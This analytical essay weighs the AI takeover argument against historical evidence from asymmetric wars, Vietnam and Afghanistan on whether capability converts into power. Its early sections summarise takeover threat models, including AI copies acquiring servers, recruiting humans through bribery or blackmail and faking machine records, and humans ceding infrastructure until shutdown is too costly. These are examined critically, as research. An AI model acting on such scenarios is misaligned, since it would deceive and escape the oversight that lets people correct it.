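# Does greater capability reliably achieve goals in complex societies? Historical cases and the AI takeover argument

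## Capability, power and the argument that AI could take over

The United States had far more money, aircraft and firepower than North Vietnam when they fought in the 1960s and early 1970s, but it failed in its main goal of preserving a separate South Vietnam. North Vietnam captured Saigon in April 1975 and got the unified state it had fought for.

Several writers argue that artificial intelligence (AI) systems much more capable than people could take over, meaning that they would gain lasting control over the world against human wishes. Part of their argument is the assumption that, in human societies, an actor with a large enough lead in ability gets what it wants. The main evidence on this assumption comes from wars, state plans, conquests and business ventures, which historians and political scientists have long studied, though this evidence is less direct than one might expect.

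### Capability and power

Capability is what an actor can do with its own skill, knowledge, speed, money, weapons and numbers. Power is the ability to get a wanted outcome when other people's actions also affect it. An engineer who can design a dam has a capability, but needs power to get the dam built on land that farmers occupy. Conversion is the step from having capability to achieving a goal. Friction is anything that makes an actor achieve less than its capability suggests, such as bad information, disobedient subordinates or an opponent who adapts. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions itself, such as running code, sending messages or spending money.

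Scholars of international relations draw much the same distinction between capability and power. In *Methods of National Power Analysis*, Kitchen (2026) warns against two fallacies that blur it. The "vehicle fallacy" equates power with the soldiers, money and guns that may produce it. Kitchen compares these to a bottle of whiskey, which can cause drunkenness only if somebody drinks it, and whose effect depends on the drinker. The "exercise fallacy" equates power with success. Few people would say that the United States was less powerful than North Vietnam, even though it lost. Kitchen therefore treats power as a probability of prevailing. This makes it hard to draw lessons from a single war, since the loser may never have had much chance of winning, or may have had good odds and bad luck.

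The best-known account of why large resources so often fail to produce results is the political scientist David Baldwin's 1979 paper *Power Analysis and World Politics*. Baldwin used the term "paradox of unrealized power" for the frequent failure of predictions about who will get their way. He considered two explanations. The strong actor may have had the right resources but used them badly, through incompetence, bad luck or lack of will. Or its resources may not have suited the task, which Baldwin compared to holding a great bridge hand while playing poker.

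Baldwin favoured the second explanation. He defined power as a relation in which A gets B to do something B would not otherwise do, so nobody can say how much power A has without specifying who B is and what A wants from B. Bombers loaded with nuclear weapons may help a state deter a nuclear attack, but they were no use for rescuing the *Pueblo*, an American naval ship that North Korea seized in 1968. A resource can even become a liability. For example, a candidate for mayor of New Haven who threatened the voters with nuclear attack would be certain to lose. On this view, the paradox arises mostly because observers add up resources without asking what they are for.

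Political resources are therefore not very fungible, meaning that one kind is hard to exchange for another. The owner of an oil field can sell it and build a factory, but a government that can deter a nuclear attack has no comparable way to trade that ability for leadership of the developing world. Baldwin did expect money, time, information and a reputation for credible threats or promises to be useful in most situations, but he thought that no political resource comes close to doing in politics what money does in a market.

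### The takeover argument

Three statements of the argument have been especially influential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, published *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* on the blog Cold Takes in 2022. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) followed in 2025 with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They differ in emphasis, but one can write the common argument as five premises:

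1. Developers will build AI systems with far more capability than people have, either because each system out-thinks any human or because a great many of them work together at high speed.
2. Some of these systems will have goals that conflict with what people want.
3. Systems with such goals will try to take control, because control helps with almost any goal.
4. A large enough advantage in capability would let AI systems prevail over human resistance.
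5. People will not stop or correct the systems before they hold that advantage.

If all five premises are true, takeover follows. The fourth is at issue here because it is a general claim about capability and outcomes, which can be tested against the many historical cases where one actor was more capable than its opponents.

The second and third premises concern whether an AI system would want control. Yudkowsky and Soares think it would, because developers train AI systems without understanding what goals the training produces. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) sets out this reasoning in detail. Others think developers can solve the problem. No war or conquest settles that dispute, and one can examine the fourth premise without taking a side in it. Karnofsky does this by assuming that "for some weird reason" AI systems coordinate to overthrow humanity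 and asking only whether they would win. Jakub Kraus's *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025) likewise separates the question of success from the difficulty of alignment (giving AI systems the goals their developers intend) and from what happens before the first superhuman system exists.

Another version of the argument mostly does not depend on the fourth premise. MIRI's *Takeover Not Required* predicts that people will willingly hand over power grids, finance and other infrastructure because AI runs them better. If two investment firms have equally good trading systems, the one that checks every recommendation makes far less money than the one that obeys blindly, and the same pressure applies elsewhere. By the time anyone wants to take back control, switching the systems off would cause deaths and cost a great deal of money, and governments would not agree to do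 it. If this is right, AI systems might never face organised resistance, and cases in which armies failed against determined populations matter less than cases in which people let a stronger party in.

### Why a lead in capability might be enough

Bostrom calls this kind of lead a decisive strategic advantage. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* defines it as strategic superiority sufficient for "complete world domination", and adds that it depends on circumstances, since a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It can be hard to tell whether even a very large lead qualifies. In the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, one participant suggested that the United States might have had such an advantage just after 1945, when it was the only country with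 atomic bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few cities would not have crippled it.

A superintelligent system, meaning one far more capable than any human, is supposed to reach this position by using its intelligence to gain every other resource. Karnofsky summarises Bostrom's list of what it could do: design better AI, break into computers around the world, manipulate people, make large sums of money, out-plan its opponents and invent weapons that are cheap and quick to build. In Baldwin's terms, this is a claim that intelligence is far more fungible than any resource he examined. The claim has some merit, because fast software running in many copies would have plenty of time and information and could earn money, which are three of the four resources Baldwin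 ranked highest. It would have to build the fourth, a reputation for credible threats and promises, among people with good reason to be suspicious of it.

Much of the support for the claim comes from analogy. Bostrom attributes humanity's dominance over other animals to a slightly larger set of mental faculties, though *Superintelligence 8* records that the computer scientist Ernest Davis disputes this account. The essay *AI can win a conflict against us* argues that people would defeat the world's chimpanzees even if the two sides were equal in number. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) compares people who hope to control a hostile superintelligence to small children trying to control an adult. Yudkowsky and Soares take their analogy from chess, where anyone can predict that the program Stockfish will beat a human, even though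 nobody can predict which moves it will play.

The chess analogy shows that people can be confident of an outcome without knowing how it will come about. It gives weaker support to the disputed claim that a more capable AI would prevail over humanity. Chess opponents start with equal pieces, see the whole board and cannot change the rules, whereas an AI system in conflict with humanity would start with few resources of its own, would have to discover much that nobody has written down, and would face opponents who control the electricity supply. Critics of the fourth premise raise these kinds of objections.

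Karnofsky describes a second route to AI takeover that does not require superintelligence. Suppose a developer trains one AI system that can do anything a person working remotely from a computer can do. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it, so the computing power used for training could afterwards run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is over a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves, and roughly 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money, rent more hardware and find ways to use it more efficiently, so that even more copies could run.

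Karnofsky concedes that people unplugging the servers would make things harder for the AI systems, but expects the systems to find a way to secure servers and property of their own. They might use bribery, blackmail or sincere promises to recruit human allies who would rent these for them, or they might take over a company's machines and fake the records of what those machines are doing. Almost every step depends on the AI copies cooperating with each other and on some people cooperating with them. Kraus points out that billions of other competent AI agents might exist by then, and that some could side with humans.

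The systems these authors described were hypothetical at the time and, in their full form, still are, but a good part of the capability has arrived. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists among recent AI results a proof about how the equations of fluid flow can break down, faster algorithms for multiplying matrices, the translation of a 500,000-line program into another language in under two weeks, and the discovery of nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system.

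AI systems may also become far more numerous. Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly growth factors, 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for investment and 3 for more efficient algorithms, and round the result of 11.25 down to 10. Ten years at that rate would multiply effective computing power by 10<sup>10</sup>, enough in principle to run 10<sup>10</sup> copies, more than the human population, for each AI system running today. They also stress that superintelligence would not be omnipotent. Most of the feats on their list are tasks in which no opponent was trying to prevent success, so they are evidence of capability but provide little evidence about whether capability converts into power.

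### What a historical case can show

A strong actor's failure does not refute the fourth premise, because the premise concerns a *large enough* advantage and its defenders can always reply that the advantage in that case was too small. A case can still show what obstacle stopped the actor. If a general lost for want of a good map, a more capable general would have found one, so the case offers little reassurance about AI. It is much less clear how extra cleverness would have helped a general who lost because the population preferred death to obedience. Similarly, when a small force wins, one can ask what it had in place of numbers and whether an AI agent could have it too.

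The answer also depends on the goal. Karnofsky uses "defeat" to mean that people "could all be killed, enslaved or forcibly contained". Baldwin's paradox concerns getting other people to act, so it applies fully to slavery, which requires the losers to keep doing what they are told. Killing requires nothing further from the victims, although an AI system would probably need a lot of human help before it could do it.

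Historical arguments can mistake a state's material strength for intelligence. The United States was richer than North Vietnam and dropped more bombs, but nobody has shown that its leaders were cleverer. A state also consists of people with competing interests, while a single AI system may not have such internal conflicts. The failures of rich states are therefore weak evidence about a superintelligence that wins by out-thinking everyone. They are better evidence about Karnofsky's second route, in which systems of roughly human ability win through numbers and resources. People who argue that AI could take over can also confuse strength with intelligence. Kraus reports that Yudkowsky and Soares compare humanity to a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern military, but the regiment would lose to soldiers who had better weapons and were no smarter than its own.

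The other problem is selection bias, the error of drawing conclusions from cases picked because of how they ended. People remember and write about surprising defeats of the strong more than the many times a large army beat a small one. A list of famous upsets therefore makes capability look nearly useless, while a list of famous conquests exaggerates its importance. One participant in Katja Grace's reading group cited the victories of Cortés and Pizarro over American empires as a precedent for AI, arguing that two such successes could not be a fluke. But two successes mean little without a count of the comparable expeditions that failed. The remedy is to use a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurs in a defined set of comparable cases, chosen before anyone looks at who won.

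## How often the stronger side wins a war

Since 1800, the side with far more people and soldiers has won about 70 percent of wars between very unequal opponents. Since 1950, it has won only about half. These figures come from one scholar's list of about 200 wars, and they depend a good deal on how one measures strength and what counts as a win.

### Two centuries of unequal wars

The political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft compiled the list in *How the Weak Win Wars* (2001). He took the asymmetric wars from the Correlates of War data set, a standard catalogue of modern wars. A war is asymmetric if one side has far greater material resources than the other. To measure this, he multiplied each side's population by the size of its armed forces and halved the stronger side's score, because great powers usually have commitments elsewhere. He included a war if the stronger side's score was still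 at least five times the weaker side's. In 1965, for example, the United States had about 194 million people and 2.5 million troops, while North Vietnam had about 19 million people and 256,000 troops. After halving, the American score was about 49 times North Vietnam's.

Multiplying population by number of soldiers makes the gaps look bigger than they are. A country with 3.2 times as many people and soldiers as its opponent has a score ten times as high, which is enough to qualify. Writing later for a general audience in *How a superpower can end up losing to the little guys* (2007), Arreguín-Toft described the weak as beating opponents "ten times more powerful", but some of those opponents were only about three times as large.

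Arreguín-Toft's 2005 book, also called *How the Weak Win Wars*, extends the count to 2003. The stronger side won 71.5 percent of 200 wars. It won 88.2 percent of those fought between 1800 and 1849, but only 48.8 percent of those fought between 1950 and 1999. The last figure is based on 21 wins in 43 wars, so judging four of them differently would change it by nine percentage points. The fall since the early nineteenth century is too large for a few doubtful cases to explain.

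### Why the weaker side sometimes wins

In his influential 1975 article *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars*, Andrew Mack argued that the weaker side cares more because its survival is at stake, while the stronger side can lose and carry on much as before. When a war goes slowly or badly, the stronger side's voters, or rival members of the elite in a dictatorship, have little reason to keep supporting it and may force their leaders to stop. Mack called this political vulnerability. It means a strong state can lose a war even if its army is undefeated. Mack also thought that a larger gap in power makes the problem worse, because the stronger side then has less at stake.

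Arreguín-Toft accepts that political vulnerability is real but doubts that the gap in power causes it. Strong states often persuade themselves that a small war is vital. Britain fought the two Boer republics in southern Africa from 1899 partly because it believed that its hold on the Cape, the sea route to India and eventually the whole empire depended on the result. Mack's theory also does not explain why some unequal wars end in weeks and others last for years, or why strong sides lose more often than they used to.

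Arreguín-Toft's own explanation is that the outcome depends on how the two sides' strategies interact. A direct strategy tries to destroy the enemy's armed forces, while an indirect one tries to destroy the enemy's will to fight. For the weak side, an indirect strategy usually means guerrilla warfare, in which fighters avoid battle and wear the enemy down. For the strong side, it means what Arreguín-Toft calls barbarism, the systematic violation of the laws of war, mainly by attacking civilians. If both sides take the same approach, the weak side has no protection against the strong side's greater resources, and the war should end quickly. If they take opposite approaches, the strong side's force is largely ineffective. For example, an army built for pitched battles cannot find guerrillas, and bombing cities tends to make their defenders more determined. The war then lasts longer, which gives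 the strong side's political vulnerability time to affect the outcome.

The results fit this pattern. Strong sides won 76 percent of the wars in which both sides took the same approach, but weak sides won 63 percent of those in which the approaches differed. Same-approach wars lasted an average of 2.7 years, compared with 4.9 years for opposite-approach wars. Arreguín-Toft also divided wars into phases when their character changed and counted each phase separately. By that count, weak sides won 78 percent of opposite-approach phases and 23 percent of same-approach ones.

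However, the theory leaves most of the strong sides' failures in the published list of cases unexplained. The list includes only 22 opposite-approach wars, and strong sides failed in 14 of them. They failed in another 35 wars in which both sides took the same approach, where the theory predicts that the strong side will win. The theory also explains little of the decline over time.

| Period | Wars | Strong side won | Opposite-approach wars |
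|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 34 | 88.2% | 5.9% |
| 1850–1899 | 78 | 79.5% | 10.1% |
| 1900–1949 | 43 | 65.1% | 16.1% |
| 1950–1999 | 43 | 48.8% | 22.2% |

The last column comes from the 2001 article, whose data end in 1998 and cover strategy for somewhat fewer wars. The share of wars fought with opposite approaches rose by about 16 percentage points. Strong sides were 39 points less likely to win these wars than same-approach wars, so the change in the mix alone would have lowered their overall win rate by about 6 points (0.16 × 39). The actual fall was almost 40 points. Strong sides became worse at winning same-approach wars, failing in 2 of about 30 before 1850 and 12 of about 30 after 1950.

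Some of the coding is also puzzling. Arreguín-Toft uses the French in Indochina, the Americans in Vietnam and the Soviets in Afghanistan as examples of conventional armies losing to guerrillas, but in his list he codes all three as same-approach wars. For Vietnam, this contradicts the article's text. Recoding them as opposite-approach wars would help the theory a little, but would still leave more than 30 failures unexplained.

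In *Rage Against the Machines* (2009), Jason Lyall and Isaiah Wilson proposed another cause of the decline. They studied 286 insurgencies between 1800 and 2005 and found that states usually beat rebels in the nineteenth century but did so less and less often in the twentieth. They mainly blamed mechanisation. Nineteenth-century armies marched on foot and got much of their food from the surrounding countryside, so soldiers dealt with villagers constantly and learned who they were. A modern army drives out from a base supplied from elsewhere and gathers much less local knowledge. Such knowledge consists of facts about particular places, people and moments, which are spread among many people and often never written down. Without these facts, soldiers struggle to tell rebels from bystanders, so they punish the wrong people, which drives some of them to join the rebels.

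Lyall and Wilson measured mechanisation by the number of soldiers per vehicle. More mechanised states were more likely to lose to rebels, and so were foreign occupiers and states whose opponents had outside help. Armies acquired vehicles over the same decades in which nationalism spread and colonial empires broke up, so statistics alone cannot fully separate these causes. Lyall and Wilson therefore also compared two American divisions in Iraq in 2003 and 2004, one heavily mechanised and one much less so. The divisions served in the same period, but they are only two cases. If Lyall and Wilson are right, mechanisation made these armies worse at fighting rebels, even though it helped them fight other armies.

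### Taking something and making someone comply

In *War Aims and War Outcomes* (2007), the political scientist Patricia Sullivan studied what major powers were trying to achieve in about 120 wars and military interventions since 1945. She distinguished brute-force aims from compliance aims. An actor can achieve a brute-force aim by seizing or destroying something, whatever the other side chooses. It can achieve a compliance aim only if other people change what they do. Capturing an island is close to a pure brute-force aim, and making a government stop supporting rebels abroad is a compliance aim. Many aims fall in between.

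Sullivan found that major powers were less likely to succeed the more their aims depended on the other side's compliance. She attributed this to what a strong state can know before a war starts. If it wants to capture an island, the result depends mostly on ships, aircraft and troops, which it can count, so it can usually avoid attacks that are bound to fail, though it will sometimes miscalculate.

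Whether a state achieves a compliance aim depends on how much suffering the target will bear before it gives in, which nobody can measure in advance. The target's leaders may not know it themselves, and they have good reason to say they will never surrender whether or not it is true, so their statements reveal little. Suppose a strong state thinks a concession is worth 5,000 of its soldiers' lives and expects the target to give in after killing 1,000 of them. If the target would really hold out until it had killed 20,000, the strong state will start the war, slowly discover its mistake and at some point give up, even if it wins every battle. With more firepower it could hurt the target faster, but it still would not know where the breaking point is. The US defense secretary Robert McNamara concluded in 1967 that reaching North Vietnam's breaking point, if there was one, would have meant something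 close to genocide.

Sullivan's distinction also helps explain some results that look odd if one considers only strategy. Arreguín-Toft finds that barbarism often works against guerrillas in military terms. Russia could not defeat the Murids, Muslim fighters in the Caucasus, while they could hide in the beech forests of Chechnya, so it eventually cut down thousands of trees, brought up heavy artillery and destroyed their mountain strongholds by 1859. France used torture to break the rebel network in the city of Algiers in 1957, but news of it turned opinion in France against the war and strengthened resistance in Algeria, which France gave up in 1962. Both campaigns destroyed their targets, but France also needed millions of Algerians to accept its rule, and the torture made that harder.

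In Iraq, the United States first had to defeat an army and then had to get Iraqis to accept a new political order. US forces defeated Saddam Hussein's army within about a month of invading in 2003, but an insurgency followed. In March 2007 Arreguín-Toft predicted that the insurgents would probably win. They did not take over the state, and the government the Americans had helped set up was still in office when US troops left in 2011. But the war lasted more than eight years, and the United States spent far more money and lost far more lives than its leaders had expected.

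### How well measured strength predicts the result

Population multiplied by soldiers is a crude measure of strength. The usual measure in research on conflict is the Composite Indicator of National Capability, or CINC. According to *The Balance of Power and War*, an online teaching chapter, CINC is based on a country's share of the world total for six things: military spending, military personnel, iron and steel production, energy use, total population and urban population. Researchers compare two countries by calculating a capability ratio from their scores.

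Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, tested how well the capability ratio predicts the outcomes of militarised disputes, in which states threaten, display or use force. Most of these disputes stop well short of war, and many end without a clear winner. The ratio predicted outcomes barely better than random guessing. They then used machine learning to estimate from past disputes how much each of the ratio's components mattered, and in what combinations. The resulting measure, the Dispute Outcome Expectations score, used the same underlying data but predicted outcomes about ten times better than the ratio did.

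So part of the problem was the formula. Researchers could have used the same figures on steel, soldiers and city-dwellers to predict the winner much more accurately. But ten times a very small improvement on guessing can still be modest, and material resources may well leave most of the variation in outcomes unexplained even when researchers use the data well.

It is unclear how much the choice of measure matters for other questions. *The Balance of Power and War* reports that measures of power correlate strongly and that switching between them seldom changes a study's results much. But when Carroll and Kenkel replaced the capability ratio with their score in 18 earlier studies, the fit usually improved.

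Capability looks more useful when states go to war. Henderson and Bayer (2018), in *Wallets, Ballots, or Bullets*, compared the effects of wealth, democracy and military capability on who wins wars between states. All three helped, and the side with greater military capabilities was more likely to win whether or not it was also richer or democratic. Because the study covers only wars between states, it leaves out most guerrilla wars and colonial rebellions, where strong sides have had much of their trouble. A state may also back down in a minor dispute, or refuse to, for reasons unrelated to who would win a war.

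In *The Power of Nations* (2018), Michael Beckley argued that the standard measures of power count a country's gross resources without subtracting what it must spend on feeding, policing and protecting its own people, so they make poor countries with large populations look much stronger than they are. He proposed multiplying a country's gross domestic product (GDP) by its GDP per person, which accounts for both size and efficiency, and found that this predicted the winners of past wars and disputes better than the standard measures.

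Arreguín-Toft's list of wars illustrates the problem with judging strength by population. It counts the Second Opium War of 1856–60 and the Sino-Japanese War of 1894–95 as defeats for the strong side because China had far more people than its opponents. It treats the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 and the Six-Day War of 1967 the same way. Yet hardly anyone would now call Britain and France the less capable side in the Second Opium War, and Japan in 1894 and Israel in 1967 had better organised and better trained forces than their more populous enemies.

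Some of the "weak" victories in the count are therefore wins by the more skilful side, so the 28.5 percent of wars that strong sides failed to win does not measure how often superior ability fails. If Beckley's criticism is right, some of these wars instead support the takeover argument.

### Wins, draws and wars that never happened

Arreguín-Toft counts stalemates and unfinished wars as failures for the strong side. This is reasonable if the question is whether the strong side got what it wanted, but it means that "the weak won" is often an exaggeration. For example, he counts the Korean War as a strong-side failure, though it ended close to where it began. The results also depend on when a researcher stops counting. His list includes the Tamil rebellion in Sri Lanka from 1983 to 1990 and Russia's war in Chechnya from 1994 to 1996 as strong-side failures, but the Sri Lankan army destroyed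 the Tamil Tigers in 2009, and Russia invaded Chechnya again in 1999 and regained control.

A list of wars also leaves out every case in which the weaker side gave in without fighting. In March 1939 Germany threatened to bomb Prague, and the Czechoslovak president let the German army in. Germany got what it wanted through superior strength, but the episode isn't counted as a war won. Weak states that choose to fight are likely to be unusually determined or to have an advantage that population figures don't measure, such as mountains or a powerful ally. If so, stronger states get their way more often than their record in war suggests.

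Strong states also tend to leave alone the opponents they expect to be most troublesome, and wars against them would have lowered the strong states' win rate. It is hard to say how large either effect is, because nobody has a complete list of the demands that strong states made or would have liked to make. The first effect is probably larger, because threatening a weak country is much easier than invading it.

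A reasonable starting estimate is that a side with a large material advantage achieves its aims in about 70 percent of the wars it fights, or about 50 percent if only wars since 1950 seem comparable. The estimate should be higher if the strong side only wants to seize or destroy something, and lower if it needs a hostile population to cooperate. The strong side probably prevails in more than 70 percent of all conflicts, including those it settles by threats.

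These estimates are for states with more people and soldiers than their opponents. An AI system trying to take over would probably begin with neither, so by Arreguín-Toft's measure it would be the weak side. Weak sides have won a fair number of wars, but many did so by outlasting a foreign power that could withdraw to its own country. Humanity could not withdraw, and would have as much reason to keep fighting as the weak sides in Mack's theory.

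## The United States in Vietnam and Afghanistan

In South Vietnam, and later in Afghanistan, the United States tried to build a government that could survive after American troops left. This was a compliance aim, because it depended on what millions of Vietnamese and Afghans chose to do. South Vietnam's government fell a little over two years after the American withdrawal, and Afghanistan's fell before the last American troops had left.

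### How the Americans kept score in Vietnam

Dell and Querubin (2017), in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, describe the American objective as a stable non-communist state that could hold back communism without massive American help. The main enemy in the countryside was the Viet Cong, a communist insurgency in the South. American planners hoped to reach a "crossover point", where the Viet Cong lost people to death and defection faster than they could recruit, and to sustain this as American troops left.

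The United States had more than half a million troops in Vietnam in 1969, and its aircraft dropped over twice the tonnage of explosives used in the Second World War. They dropped four times as much on South Vietnam, the country the Americans were defending, as on the North. This was about 500 pounds for each inhabitant of the South.

American forces struggled to find the enemy. Many Viet Cong were part-time fighters who stayed close to their own villages, and only their neighbours could reliably tell them from other farmers. The Viet Cong also had sympathisers in almost every branch of the South Vietnamese army. Bombing risked fewer American lives, but half the bombs from a common type of bomber landed more than 447 feet from the target, far enough to hit the wrong people.

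The war in Vietnam had no front line, so commanders needed another way to tell whether they were winning. The Army counted enemy dead, ammunition fired and days that large units spent on operations, while the Air Force counted flights and bomb tonnage. Most of these figures measured effort. The body count measured a result, but it gave soldiers a reason to kill civilians and report them as guerrillas. In 1970 the Army's general counsel saw "a certain inescapable logic" in the accusation that pressure to raise the body count led troops to break the rules on when they could fire.

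American and South Vietnamese officials introduced a more ambitious measure, the Hamlet Evaluation System, in 1967. At first, American advisers graded each hamlet from A (very secure) to E (very insecure). Two studies in 1968 found that these grades often did not match conditions in the hamlets, so a consulting firm designed a replacement based on 169 questions about security, politics and the local economy.

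A computer sorted most of the answers into 19 groups. For each group, it first treated all five grades as equally likely, then used Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence, to calculate how likely each grade was given the answers. It counted an A as 5 points, a B as 4 and so on down to 1, averaged these points weighted by the probabilities, and rounded the result to a whole number. It then combined the 19 rounded scores, two or three at a time, into one grade for the hamlet.

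If the computer gave a hamlet a 61 percent chance of being an A on one group of questions, a 29 percent chance of being a B and a 10 percent chance of being a C, the average was 4.51 (counting A as 5, B as 4 and C as 3), which rounded up to an A. With chances of 59, 31 and 10 percent, the average was 4.49 and the hamlet got a B, though a difference this small meant very little. To apply Bayes's rule, the designers had to know how likely each answer was in a secure or an insecure hamlet. For at least some questions, they got these likelihoods by surveying military officers. The officers disagreed widely, so the designers threw out the most extreme replies and averaged the rest.

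### What the bombing did

Air planners considered the grades when they assigned bombing missions in advance. Most studies of bombing are distorted because planners usually bomb places where insurgents are already gaining ground, so bombed places would look worse even if the bombs had no effect. Dell and Querubin avoided this problem by comparing hamlets just above and just below a rounding threshold, which were nearly identical except that the ones below it got a worse grade. To find these hamlets, they recovered the survey answers from old computer tapes and recalculated the unrounded scores, which no planner had ever seen.

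In the quarter after grading, the share of months with air or artillery strikes near populated areas was 5.4 percentage points higher for hamlets just below a threshold than for those just above, compared with an average of 28 percent. Before grading, the two groups had similar amounts of bombing and insurgent activity. The grades had no effect on bombing in 1969, when the computer was already calculating them but nobody passed them on to planners. The grades also did not seem to affect where ground troops or development teams went, so bombing is the likely cause of any later differences between the two groups.

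From grading until the American withdrawal, the share of months with strikes differed by 4.4 percentage points across the threshold. The average hamlet had strikes in 26 percent of months, about six times that gap. Estimating the effect of average bombing compared with none therefore means multiplying the differences in outcomes across the threshold by about six.

| Outcome | Sample average | Estimated effect of average bombing |
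|---|---|---|
| Viet Cong guerrilla squad active in the village | 38% | +27 points |
| Viet Cong political branch active | 25% | +25 points |
| Armed Viet Cong present in the hamlet | 19% | +15 points |
| Viet Cong attack on local forces, officials or civilians | 16% | +9 points |
| Local government systematically collects taxes | 70% | −25 points |
| Access to primary school | 88% | −16 points |
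| Participation in non-communist civic groups | 29% | −13 points |

Bombing therefore strengthened the insurgents and weakened the government it was meant to protect. The village squads consisted of local people, so their growth suggests that the insurgents were gaining recruits, not just moving fighters in from elsewhere. Dell and Querubin found little sign that bombing drove peasants into the cities. Some American strategists had expected it to, which would have made the peasants easier for the government to control. When bombing reduced a hamlet's security, its next grade in the scoring system fell, and planners became more likely to bomb it again.

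The exact sizes of the effects are uncertain, because multiplying a small difference by six also multiplies the error. The true effect on guerrilla squads could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 49 points. The estimates also apply only to hamlets that planners bombed because of a marginally worse grade. Where planners had good intelligence about a valuable target, they would have bombed whatever the grade, perhaps with better results. Separate military records and opinion surveys show effects in the same direction as the figures from American advisers, which one might otherwise distrust because the advisers had careers to protect.

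Bombardment does not always backfire like this. Dell and Querubin cite a study of Chechnya by Jason Lyall, who found that insurgent attacks fell substantially in villages that Russian artillery had shelled.

### The Army and the Marines

The Marine Corps fought the insurgency differently from the Army. It placed small units in villages to work with local militias, built schools and clinics, and used less firepower. The Army preferred large raids and heavy artillery. When it took over some districts from the Marines in 1967, it fired far more ammunition than the Marines had, even on days when it met no enemy, and people there became refugees five times as fast.

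The Marines commanded the northernmost of South Vietnam's four military regions, and the Army commanded the next one south. The line between them followed an old provincial boundary, so Dell and Querubin could compare about 300 hamlets within 25 kilometres of it. Hamlets on the Marine side were 56 percentage points less likely to have armed Viet Cong present, and the Viet Cong attacked them much less often. In a survey, people in the Marine region were also more likely to call the American presence beneficial and to trust the South Vietnamese government. The survey covered only 13 hamlets near the boundary, so this comparison uses places up to 100 kilometres away, where other differences could matter more.

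The Marines' methods probably explain much of the gap, although the two services also differed in how they assigned officers. But the Marines had no detectable effect on the Viet Cong's political branch, which was active in most hamlets on both sides of the boundary. Neither local government nor civic life improved by a statistically significant amount. The Marines seem to have made villages safer and friendlier without giving South Vietnam the political organisation it needed to survive alone.

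In Vietnam, soldiers served 12 months and Marines 13, and Army officers typically spent half their year in staff jobs. A man who had learned which families in a district were feuding, or which official was stealing, soon went home, and his replacement had to learn these things from scratch.

### Paying for a state in Afghanistan

The United States invaded Afghanistan in 2001 to break up al-Qaeda, the group behind that year's September 11 attacks, and to stop the country from sheltering terrorists. The United States quickly overthrew the Taliban, the Islamist movement in power, and then took on the much larger task of building a democratic state in one of the world's poorest countries.

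In 2008 Congress created an audit office, the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR), which closed in January 2026. According to SIGAR's *Final Report* (2025), Congress set aside $144.7 billion for reconstruction up to the withdrawal in 2021, in addition to $763 billion for fighting the war. Nearly $90 billion of the reconstruction money went to the Afghan army and police. By the end of 2014, reconstruction funding had exceeded, after inflation, what the United States spent on 16 European countries under the Marshall Plan.

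The Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR) identified between $26 billion and $29.2 billion of waste, fraud and abuse. This is 18 to 20 percent of the money Congress provided for reconstruction through mid-2025, though nobody has shown that the rest was well spent. Some of it was theft, but the largest items were whole programmes that failed, including $7.3 billion to suppress the drug trade and $4.7 billion to stabilise areas that troops had cleared of insurgents. The Pentagon also paid $486 million for 20 transport planes that barely flew, and 16 of them were sold as scrap for $32,000 in total.

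Much of the trouble came from spending too fast. Congress provided almost 40 percent of the money in fiscal years 2009 to 2012, far more than Afghan institutions could absorb. A ministry with a few competent accountants can't supervise hundreds of new contracts. But superiors often judged American commanders by how much they spent from a fund for local projects, because spending, like bomb tonnage in Vietnam, was easy to count. SIGAR found that large sums of stabilisation money often worsened local conflicts, fed corruption and increased support for the insurgents. High staff turnover also hampered at least some of the work, such as the effort to expand Afghan trade.

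The United States also had a principal-agent problem, the difficulty of getting those who act for you to pursue your goals and not their own. It relied on Afghan politicians, commanders and contractors to act for it. They wanted American money and protection, but many also wanted to get rich, beat local rivals or keep their relatives in office. They knew far more about Afghanistan than the Americans did, so they could often use American power for these purposes.

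In Kandahar, for instance, the governor Gul Agha Sherzai told foreign troops that his personal enemies were Taliban. The British general Nick Carter recalled that "we believed him", and thought that the resulting attacks drove people into the insurgency. Abdul Raziq, later a police commander in the same province, did keep order. An American general explained that "he killed anyone who crossed him", but the United States still trained and paid his men.

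A principal can normally threaten to fire a disloyal agent, but the Americans believed they needed these men, and the men knew it. In 2010 Afghan investigators recorded Mohammad Zia Salehi, an aide to President Hamid Karzai, asking for a bribe. Karzai had Salehi released within hours of his arrest, and prosecutors eventually dropped the case. *The New York Times* reported that the CIA had been paying Salehi. If so, one American agency employed him while others were building a corruption case against him. In 2020 foreign donors still covered about three-quarters of Afghan public spending, yet SIGAR found that the Afghan government did not believe the Americans would leave.

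Afghan officers also invented soldiers and police to pocket the extra salaries. On 14 August 2021, when the Taliban held most of the country, the payroll still listed 112,924 police and recorded 93.5 percent of them as present for duty. President Joe Biden had said that Afghan forces numbered 300,000. Khalid Payenda, a former acting finance minister, thought the real figure was 40,000 to 50,000 at best.

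### The collapse of August 2021

In *Collapse of the Tutorial-Proxy State*, the sociologist Randall Collins (2021) explains what happened next as a tipping point. Joining the fight is usually the risky choice in a war, but when people expect one side to lose, staying with that side becomes more dangerous because the winners may take revenge. So each commander has to guess what the others will do.

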